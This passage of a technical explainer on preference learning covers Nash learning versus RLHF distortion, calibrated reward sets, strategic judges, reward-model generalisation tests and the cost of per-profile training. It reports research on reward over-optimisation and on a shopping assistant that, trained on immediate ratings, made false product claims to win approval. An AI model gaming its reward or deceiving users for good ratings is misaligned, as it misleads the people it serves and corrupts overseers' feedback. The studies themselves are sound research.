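Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, attains this bound exactly. It replaces the single score with a game between two policies. Each is trained to generate responses that people prefer to the other's, while staying within a set KL distance of the reference policy. Training looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no permitted rival can beat on average.

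The guarantee follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The equilibrium policy at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average value. A small difference in value changes the probability that an option is chosen by at most $s/4$ per unit of value. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the average change is $\sigma(s)-\tfrac12$ per unit. When two policies tie, their average values can therefore differ by no more than the ratio of these two numbers, which is the bound above. The argument holds for any population, any choice of comparison pairs and any KL limit.

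Nash learning can also represent a majority cycle. For the earlier cycle of brief, detailed and warm answers, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. This makes the policy unpredictable, but if it always gave the same answer, two-thirds of people would prefer another one.

### Does RLHF serve people well on average?

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, it gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion then grows at least linearly with $s$, at about twice the rate for Nash learning, and at most with the square of $s$. With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially. In their analysis, DPO has the same solution as RLHF, so it does no better.

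Their proof uses three responses. With $s = 4.6$, the values could be:

| Group | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but $b$ wins 4.9% of its comparisons with $c$ and $a$ wins only 4.6%, because a few people strongly prefer $b$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and splits its responses evenly between $a$ and $b$. The KL constraint prevents the policy from producing $c$ much more often, so the only real choice is between $a$ and $b$. RLHF trains the policy to produce $b$, and people get about a fifth of the value they could have had. With $s = 10$ and a suitably smaller minority, they would get about one five-hundredth.

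In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply presented in 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this failure comes from the data and isn't a basic property of RLHF. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how high or low a score can go. They measure the mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that supplied the compared responses by $B$, an upper bound on the log ratio of their probabilities. For a representative range of KL weights, the distortion grows like $sB$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it grows only in proportion to $s$, which matches Nash learning up to a constant factor.

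The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, and the one in their example is extreme, because almost every comparison in the data involves one response that the reference policy hardly ever gives. They left open what happens when the distributions match. According to the summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers, a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

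The favourable result therefore applies best when judges compare responses sampled from the reference policy. It applies less well when a developer reuses a public dataset whose responses came from another model, or keeps adding data from several generations of a policy. Choosing pairs selectively is also risky, because Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF may be unbounded, even for a fixed $s$. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in that case.

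Both analyses assume that everyone has the same choice sharpness and that the policy can learn the ideal distribution for each prompt. Neither tests a trained language model. They show how badly a method could do in the worst population, and it may do much better in a typical one.

### Calibrated sets of rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement by replacing the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the reward models that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. When people split 80/20 on a pair, a single ranking has to predict 100% or 0%, so it is off by at least 20 percentage points. Two opposite rankings weighted 0.8 and 0.2 match the split exactly. Three equally weighted rankings can also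 reproduce the cycle of brief, detailed and warm answers.

A developer can fit such a set without knowing who made each choice, as long as several people judged each pair. The reward models then needn't correspond to any real groups, because many different populations would produce the same percentages. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known percentages, but a small set can come close. If a developer could copy the rankings of 25 people drawn at random, the typical error would be at most about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues built sets experimentally by adding one reward model at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones hadn't captured. These sets were better calibrated than the best possible single ranking.

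A calibrated set could include a reward model that most people would find abhorrent. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers with only a limited loss of calibration. But they identify outliers by how often they disagree with the population, so this method wouldn't remove a reward model that reflects a harmful but common view.

Each reward model in the set trains its own policy. The system can pick one of these policies at random for each request, with probability proportional to the policy's weight, in which case it behaves like a single shared policy. It can also show users several responses or let them choose a policy.

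### Whom each rule protects

The 80/20 example shows how these rules distribute benefits. The majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the minority values them at 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose that everyone reliably picks the response they value more, that the reference policy is even, and that the KL penalty matters only where the table gives a value of β:

| Rule | Share of responses that are A | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Average value |
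|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Preference matching, or sampling from a calibrated set | 80% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Highest average value | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee for average value, but here it does no better than standard RLHF. It avoids policies that most people would vote to replace, and the 80% majority has no reason to replace A. Proportional rules give the minority a share of the responses, but each user still gets a random response, so a student who needs financial aid information would see it only one time in five.

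The last two rows assume that the developer knows how strongly people feel, which comparisons made by reliable choosers don't reveal. Maximising average value favours the minority only because its members feel strongly. If they valued B at 0.4, A would have the higher average and the policy would again choose A. Only the worst-off rule protects a group regardless of its size, but it lowers the average.

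Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use human ratings in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to show that a good average can hide losses within groups. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and trained each method on one simulated choice per person. They measured distortion by comparing each policy's value for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise, with the value of the best fixed mix of coffees for each group. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a policy that ignored the data and served all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised average value across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

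A developer should therefore choose a rule according to how much harm a bad response could do. A high average is a reasonable aim for an assistant's default tone, because a user who dislikes the tone loses little. The worst-off rule is safer if a poor default could keep some people from information they need.

### Judges who answer strategically

All these results assume that people report their real preferences. People can benefit from misreporting under Borda count and other rules, and the kind of misreporting that helps them differs from rule to rule.

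If the developer averages numerical ratings, people gain by exaggerating. In the 80/20 example, the majority could rate A at 1 and B at 0. The averages would then be 0.82 for A and 0.20 for B, so the policy would give A every time. A cap on ratings limits how far people can exaggerate but doesn't remove the incentive.

Under the worst-off rule, a group gains by appearing worse off than it is. If the majority claims that B is worth nothing to it, the policy gives A two-thirds of the time instead of half. The majority's real value then rises from 0.55 to about 0.57, and the minority's falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Members of a group can do something similar in comparison data by coordinating their answers, since perfectly consistent answers look like a strong preference.

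Nash learning gives people no reason to lie about their preferences when there are only two responses, but it can when there are three. In the cycle, the first group ranks the brief answer first, the detailed one second and the warm one last, and the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If these people value the answers at 1, 0.8 and 0, the policy is worth 0.6 to them on average. If they pretend to prefer the detailed answer to the brief one, the detailed answer beats both others and the policy always gives it, which is worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.6.

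The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers deterministic rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win, every such rule either gives one person all the power or can reward someone for lying. If the system instead picks a judge at random and gives that judge's favourite response, nobody can gain by lying. Drawing policies from a calibrated set resembles this procedure, so it is probably harder to manipulate, but the table shows that proportional rules can have a low average value.

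How much this matters depends on who supplies the data. A paid contractor usually has little to gain from misreporting, and may not know how the training works. But when about 20 people supply 80% of the comparisons, as they once did at Anthropic, each has considerable influence. User feedback carries a greater risk, because an organised group could coordinate its ratings and would benefit directly from the result. A developer can limit how many judgements it accepts from each person and check whether suspiciously similar answers came from linked accounts.

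### The limit of a shared policy

A shared policy gives two people who enter the same input the same probability of each response, whatever rule the developer used in training. Suppose two women ask in identical words whether to move a father with dementia into a care home. One wants advice that puts family duty first, and the other wants advice that gives her own life equal weight. If the policy gives the first kind of advice with probability $p$, it gives the second kind with probability at most $1-p$. The chance that both women get the advice they want is at most $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%.

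Brodkey and colleagues express the same limit in terms of value. If half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, every shared policy over those two responses has an average value of 0.5. A policy that can depend on which half a user belongs to can reach 1. More data, a better reward model or a fairer rule won't raise the shared policy's average.

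Sometimes a third response helps, such as an answer that sets out both positions. It might be worth 0.8 to each woman, and a shared policy can always give it. The limit matters most when people want incompatible things and no compromise satisfies them, as with friendly and unfriendly answers.

To go further, the policy needs information about the user in its input. Brodkey and colleagues train a policy that also receives a user's group memberships, and prove that it can give every group the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. In the coffee study, this reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulates. If membership is unrelated to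 preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a shared policy.

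## Testing whether learned preferences hold for new people, data and times

The guarantees for shared and group-based policies assume that the comparisons are representative of the people, prompts and responses in actual use. Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside a random sample of comparisons and counting how many choices it predicts correctly. But those comparisons come from the same judges, prompt sources, response generators and period as the training data, so a good score is evidence only about data collected under those conditions.

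A preference signal can fail to carry over in four ways, and each needs its own test:

| What changes | How to test for it | Could it fail with a single judge? |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Hold out every comparison made by some of the judges | No |
| The dataset | Train on one dataset and test on another | Yes, though a change of judges often adds to the problem |
| The responses, because training has changed the policy | Ask people to judge fresh outputs from the policy at several stages of training | Yes |
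| The time of the judgement | Ask the same people again once they know how the answer turned out | Yes |

Only the first failure depends on variation between people. Suppose a developer trains an assistant entirely on her own choices and is its only user. If she made those choices about recipes, the reward model may score her work emails inaccurately. Policy training will still steer the assistant towards responses that the reward model overrates. She may also like a piece of advice on Monday and learn on Friday that it was wrong. Neither recruiting more varied judges nor personalising the assistant solves these problems.

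### New people

A random split puts most judges in both the training and test sets. If a few judges supply most of the data, as they once did at Anthropic, the test mainly measures how well the reward model predicts those few. If judges write their own prompts, the model may also learn a person's taste without an identifier, by recognising their subjects and phrasing. Testing only on judges left out of training prevents this.

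Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, ran such a test on PRISM, which contains people's scores for model responses as well as their written opinions. Within each of seven countries, they put 85% of the users in the training set and 15% in the test set. They then compared a general-purpose reward model with versions of it that they had fine-tuned on one country's training users. The table shows how often each predicted the choices of unseen users:

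| Country | General model | Fine-tuned on the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

Choices made by people from the same country helped predict the choices of unseen users in most of these countries, but barely helped in Australia and made predictions worse in South Africa. Even after fine-tuning, the models mispredicted nearly four in ten choices.

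Some of those errors are unavoidable because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choices 68% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect model of every individual could predict at most 80% of choices, because someone who picks their favoured response with probability 0.8 repeats a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A test on new people should therefore include some repeat judgements, so that developers know the highest accuracy a model could achieve.

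Oh and colleagues also tried training only on comparisons where a country's judges disagreed with the general model, to focus on what was distinctive about that country. Average accuracy on unseen users fell to 47%, worse than guessing. Apparently, many of the preferences that carry over from one person to another within a country are ones they share with people elsewhere. The researchers recovered the loss by giving less weight to the comparisons that contradicted the general model most strongly. Their best version reached 63.4%, slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, using between a third and half of the data.

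The study held out people but not countries, since each fine-tuned model was tested on users from the same country as its training data. To learn whether a reward model works in a new country, a developer would have to leave that country out of training, and repeat this for each country. PRISM's participants also held their own conversations, so testing on unseen users meant testing on new prompts too. Asking new people to judge the same comparisons as the original participants would isolate the effect of changing the people.

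The number of people matters more than the number of choices in these tests. Fifty people who make 40 choices each give 2,000 test comparisons, but if the model predicts some people's choices far better than others', the average is much less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent choices. A good average can also hide people whom the model predicts badly, so a developer should check the results for the worst-predicted people. If a method is given a few of each new person's choices before predicting the rest, the test is easier and the results aren't comparable with these.

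### New datasets

A reward model trained on a public dataset may have to score kinds of prompts and responses that it never saw in training. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured how much the choice of dataset matters. They kept the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and trained only a final scoring layer on top of it, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. All four reward models then took the same test, on comparisons from UltraFeedback:

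| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit replies) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the gap between the scores of two responses. A large margin protects against error, because a reward model still ranks the responses correctly if its estimate of the margin is off by less than the margin. Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons determine the scores that matter in the test. If a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, connectivity is zero, and no amount of such data can show whether A is better than C.

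The general definition considers every pair of reward models, $f$ and $g$, that training could produce:

$$\kappa=\min_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\Big[\big((f(y_1)-f(y_2))-(g(y_1)-g(y_2))\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\,[\,f(y)-g(y)\,]}$$

The numerator is small when $f$ and $g$ predict nearly the same gaps on the training pairs, and the denominator is large when they disagree about the test responses. A low $\kappa$ therefore means two reward models could make similar predictions on the training pairs but rank the test responses differently.

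Suppose the score is a weighted sum of safety and detail. In each training pair, the responses differ by 1 in safety but by 0.1 in detail, while test responses vary independently in both, with a variance of 1. Two reward models that differ by 1 in the weight they give to detail predict gaps only 0.1 apart in training, so κ = 0.1² / 1 = 0.01. If the training pairs also differed by 1 in detail, independently of safety, κ would be 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error of the estimated gaps that is proportional to 1/κ, so the limit is 100 times higher for the first dataset.

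They combine the two ideas in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds for any threshold $k$:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(\text{true gap}\ge k\big)-\frac{C}{k^2\,\kappa}$$

Here $C$ shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term rewards large margins, but a low $\kappa$ can cancel the benefit.

That explains why large margins alone were not enough for transfer. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had large margins, but many of their comparisons concern safety and give little information about what makes an ordinary answer good. SHP had smaller margins and much higher connectivity, and its reward model was about four points more accurate than either of theirs. High connectivity wasn't enough either, since SHP had more of it than UltraFeedback's own training data and still did worse. Connectivity also predicts accuracy only roughly, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and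 did at least as well.

This result has two limits. The test labels came from another reward model, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model. Connectivity measures coverage on the assumption that the same underlying reward applies to both datasets. If the judges for the two datasets have opposite preferences, a reward model can have high connectivity and still be wrong.

### Labels from weaker models

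A good result on familiar data can also hide failure elsewhere when the labels come from a model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a small reward model on a dataset's own labels and had it label further comparisons, from which a larger model then learned. Researchers study this arrangement, called weak-to-strong generalisation, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The table shows the reward models that learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, and their accuracy on that dataset and two others:

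| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher (1 billion parameters) | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student (8 billion), teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large student with the proposed remedy | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model trained on the test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

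The student looks successful on HelpSteer3, where it beats its teacher, but it is barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. The weak labels are only part of the reason. As the fourth row shows, a large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels reached just 61.0% on Anthropic's data, more than 11 points below a model trained on that data. Across all their transfers between datasets, Le and colleagues found that ordinary students fell short by an average of 6.4 points. Changing the dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points and the weak labels for about 1.2.

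Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the usual preference loss. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the student's internal representation of a response and that of a frozen copy of the original model. It resembles the KL penalty in policy training but constrains representations instead of output probabilities. ANCHOR cut the drop from weak labels to 0.2 points on average and added about 14% to training time. It can do little about the other 5.2 points, and it sometimes backfired. With Qwen models, a student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data, below its teacher's 59.4%.

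The experiments can't show which difference between the datasets lowers accuracy. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens and Anthropic's average 56, and the datasets also differ in their prompts, judges and instructions. A developer could test this by having one group of judges label samples from both datasets under the same instructions. The cause would be the judges or instructions if accuracy recovered, and the text if it didn't.

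Some learned preferences transferred well to new data. A large Qwen model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data reached 75.2% on UltraFeedback, only about two points below one trained on UltraFeedback itself. *CRISP* (2026) reports reward models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained to judge whether a response suits a cultural situation. They picked better responses than much larger general reward models did, on the project's own test and on a second cultural benchmark, CultureForest. Their training data covered the quality that both tests measured.

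### The policy's own outputs

Policy training itself changes the data the reward model scores, because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when a policy is optimized against a learned reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. This let them score every output with both the learned reward and the gold one. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. All the labels came from one fixed set of scores, so disagreement between people can't have caused the fall.

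Their work left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the average improvement over the reference policy is at most

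$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the data term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the labels carry no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best of those, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

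More data raises the limit very slowly under this formula. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000. The KL limit should grow by about as much as ln(pM), so a hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. A policy that exceeds the KL limit risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, including those with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted existing responses, so it is still unclear how well the numbers apply to full reinforcement learning with human judges.

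Newer forms of reward have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as the reward and a separate medical benchmark as the gold measure. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

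A fall isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses it selects.

#### Flexible preference models

Majority cycles are one reason to replace scores with a model that predicts the choice for each pair directly, which Nash learning can use. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue that this flexibility may make a model easier to exploit. They consider $K$ responses to one prompt, with $n$ judgements of every pair, and suppose that a single score per response really does describe people's preferences. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in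 any predicted choice rate is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}\;\;\text{(each pair separately)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\;\;\text{(one score per response)}$$

For 100 responses, 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, the error limit is about 25 percentage points for the flexible model and 4 for the scoring model, and larger errors give a policy more to exploit. The scoring model does better because it uses each response's comparisons with all 99 others, while the flexible model uses only the judgements of the pair in question.

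This is a toy argument that compares upper limits on error and doesn't measure exploitation. It also assumes that preferences form no cycles, which is the case that suits scores best. In practice, flexible models also share information between similar pairs, which should narrow the difference. A developer with little data and no sign of cycles has some reason to keep the simpler model. Anyone relying on Nash learning's guarantees should check how accurate the underlying choice rates are.

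#### Checking a policy during training

To detect over-optimisation, a developer can save the policy at several stages, collect new human comparisons of its outputs, and plot people's preferences alongside the reward model's score. Bai and colleagues instead train a separate reward model on each half of the existing data, then optimise the policy against one and score it with the other. This costs less, but it misses any error that both halves share. If judges throughout the dataset failed to check whether links worked, both reward models will score responses with broken links too highly.

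Disagreement among several reward or preference models can show where new judgements would be most useful. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and tested them on 37,614 held-out comparisons. The models' average prediction was right 92% of the time where they agreed most closely and 59% where they disagreed most. A language model supplied the correct answers in this test too. Disagreement also misses some errors, because all five models can make the same mistake.

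Developers can then train a new reward model with the new judgements, as in Anthropic's weekly rounds. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### Later judgements by the same people

A person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. A shopping assistant that falsely says a television has the right resolution will get a good rating if the customer rates it before opening the box, and training on such ratings rewards the false claim.

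In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way round this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant gives its advice, a language model simulates the user's decision and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. The outcome depends on the product's real features, not on the assistant's claims about them, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the assistant's rating.

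A language model served as the evaluator during training. Satisfaction rose steadily with immediate ratings, but the simulated customers' actual benefit fell below zero. Both rose with hindsight ratings.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They decided whether to buy, rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the item. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

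| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who tested only on immediate ratings, even from entirely new people, would not have seen that one assistant was much worse. Testing of the GPT-4o update had a similar problem, since users in the trial seemed to like the model.

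Hindsight training also improved performance on other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping conversations, but hindsight training raised the average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback resulted in a score of 0.43.

The experiment tested only a narrow form of hindsight. The participants learned a fact about a product shortly after choosing it, and the researchers had assigned them their requirements. They didn't live with a decision or change what they wanted. Many questions also have no outcome that settles them. A year after moving her father into a care home, a woman will know more about how he is doing but may still be unsure whether she chose rightly.

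*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a proposal for collecting feedback over time, but it includes a small trial that followed people's own use of chatbots. The researchers built a browser extension that asks for a rating after certain conversations and again when a related email suggests that the user may have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

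Ratings of trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on a chatbot to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Trust was the only one of five reported qualities that changed by a statistically significant amount, at p = 0.045. This finding is weak, because five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. More than two-thirds of the conversations concerned homework, and the researchers did not train a model on the later ratings.

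A larger study would need a comparison group who rate the same answers again without learning anything new. Otherwise, a developer could mistake ordinary inconsistency for a considered change of mind. Random reversals should roughly cancel out in an average, while people who discover that advice was wrong shift their ratings in one direction, as the shoppers did.

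## What it costs to train a model for each preference profile

The most direct way past the limit of a shared policy is to train a separate policy for each preference profile. If the profile is a set of trade-off weights, the developer can reuse the reward models and change only how training combines them. If the profile is one person's choices, the developer also needs new comparisons to train a new reward model.

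### One RLHF run per set of weights

Suppose a developer has one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To serve users who want a 70/30 balance, the developer trains a policy on 0.7 times the first reward plus 0.3 times the second. A 60/40 balance requires another training run, which starts again from the reference policy.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the compute needed to train a separate LLaMA-2-7B policy for each preference profile. They trained eleven policies, shifting the preference weight from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness in steps of 0.1. The runs took 101.94 GPU hours on 80 GB A100s, or about 9.3 GPU hours each. The dataset has about 30,000 training prompts, so generating a response, scoring it and updating the policy took roughly one GPU second per prompt.

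The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights move in steps of $1/k$ and there are $m$ objectives, the number of possible sets is

$$N=\binom{k+m-1}{m-1}$$

because sharing out $k$ equal steps among $m$ objectives is the same as placing $m-1$ dividers in a row of $k$ items. With steps of 0.1, $k$ is 10:

| Objectives | Sets of weights | GPU hours at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
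| 2 | 11 | about 100 |
| 3 | 66 | about 610 |
| 4 | 286 | about 2,650 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 9,300 |

Halving the step to 0.05 raises the last row to 10,626 sets and about 98,000 GPU hours. A coarser grid takes less compute but may miss what some users want, since a small change in the weights can greatly change the best policy. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason why one run per trade-off doesn't scale. But a developer rarely needs the whole grid. Only 126 of the 1,001 sets have nonzero weights on all five objectives, and a developer who knows which trade-offs people ask for could train just a dozen policies.

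These figures are for a small model and are a poor guide to the price of training a frontier one. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, even the 9,300 hours would cost less than $20,000. But Lee and colleagues used an old 7-billion-parameter model, limited responses to 128 tokens and trained only a small set of added parameters. A frontier model is much larger and may generate thousands of tokens per response. Only the growth in the number of runs is the same for models of any size.

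### Comparisons, storage, serving and retraining

A profile made of trade-off weights needs no new human judgements. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model for one person typically needs thousands of judgements, and they call a separate model for each user "often infeasible". At one minute per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would take that person 33 hours. Their method needs only 10 to 20 choices from a new user because it first learns a few shared reward functions from other people.

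Storage is a smaller problem. A full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 1,001 copies would take about 14 TB. Keeping them all loaded and ready to use is more expensive. An 80 GB GPU can hold five copies with a little working space, so the developer would need 201 GPUs, even if most profiles had no active users.

Each policy also needs testing. A developer can't assume that the 70/30 policy is safe just because the 60/40 policy passed a safety evaluation. If the evaluation uses 1,000 prompts, 1,001 policies produce about a million responses to check.

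When the developer replaces the base model, all of the policies become out of date and the developer has to repeat every run. A change in one user's preferences requires no new runs if the grid already contains the new weights. But if users start to care about a third objective, the grid grows from 11 sets of weights to 66, which requires 55 new runs.

### Merging one expert per objective

Rame and colleagues reduce the number of runs to one per objective. Their method, Rewarded Soups, has three steps:

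1. Start from one fine-tuned model and train a separate copy on each reward. Each copy becomes an expert in one objective.
2. When a user supplies trade-off weights, average the experts' parameters in those proportions. For a 70/30 balance, every number in the new model is 0.7 times the number in the first expert plus 0.3 times the number in the second.
3. Run the averaged model as an ordinary model.

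In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, training the two experts took 18.53 GPU hours, less than a fifth of the time for the eleven runs. Five objectives would need about 46 GPU hours instead of 9,300. Personalized Soups, which Jang and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to opposing styles, such as simple versus expert and friendly versus unfriendly. Six experts cover the eight combinations of three such choices, and twenty experts cover the 1,024 combinations of ten.

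It is surprising that averaging works at all, since a language model is far from a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of expert $i$, and $R_k(\theta)$ the average score that a model with parameters $\theta$ gets on reward $k$. The assumption is that, for every reward and every set of weights,

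$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one expert scores 2 for helpfulness and the other scores 0, an equal merge must score at least 1, their average. This condition is plausible when the experts share a starting point and training doesn't move them far from it, but it fails for models trained from scratch. It is also a weak condition, because a developer could get the same average score by picking one of the experts at random for each request. Rewarded Soups must therefore also assume that the merged models include the best trade-offs that training could reach.

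Rame and colleagues checked this on summarisation by measuring the area between each method's results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate runs. On Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

#### Why a merge can miss the best compromise

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how merging can fail. In a simplified version of their example, a model has a single parameter $y$ and there are two rewards:

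$$r_1=-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-4(y+1)^2$$

The first expert settles at $y=1$ and the second at $y=-1$. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the merge gives $y=0$, with an average reward of −2.5. The best value is $y=-0.6$, with an average reward of −1.6. The second reward falls four times as fast as $y$ moves away from its peak, so a good compromise is closer to the second expert. Each expert's parameters show where its reward peaks but not how steeply it falls from there.

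Their remedy is to train each expert on a mixture of rewards. In the example, one expert learns from 40% of the first reward and 60% of the second, and the other learns from the reverse. They settle at about −0.71 and −0.45, and their average, −0.58, is almost the best value. The developer then has to convert the user's weights into merging proportions. With two objectives and a mixture of 70/30, the proportions $a_1$ and $a_2$ solve

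$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}$$

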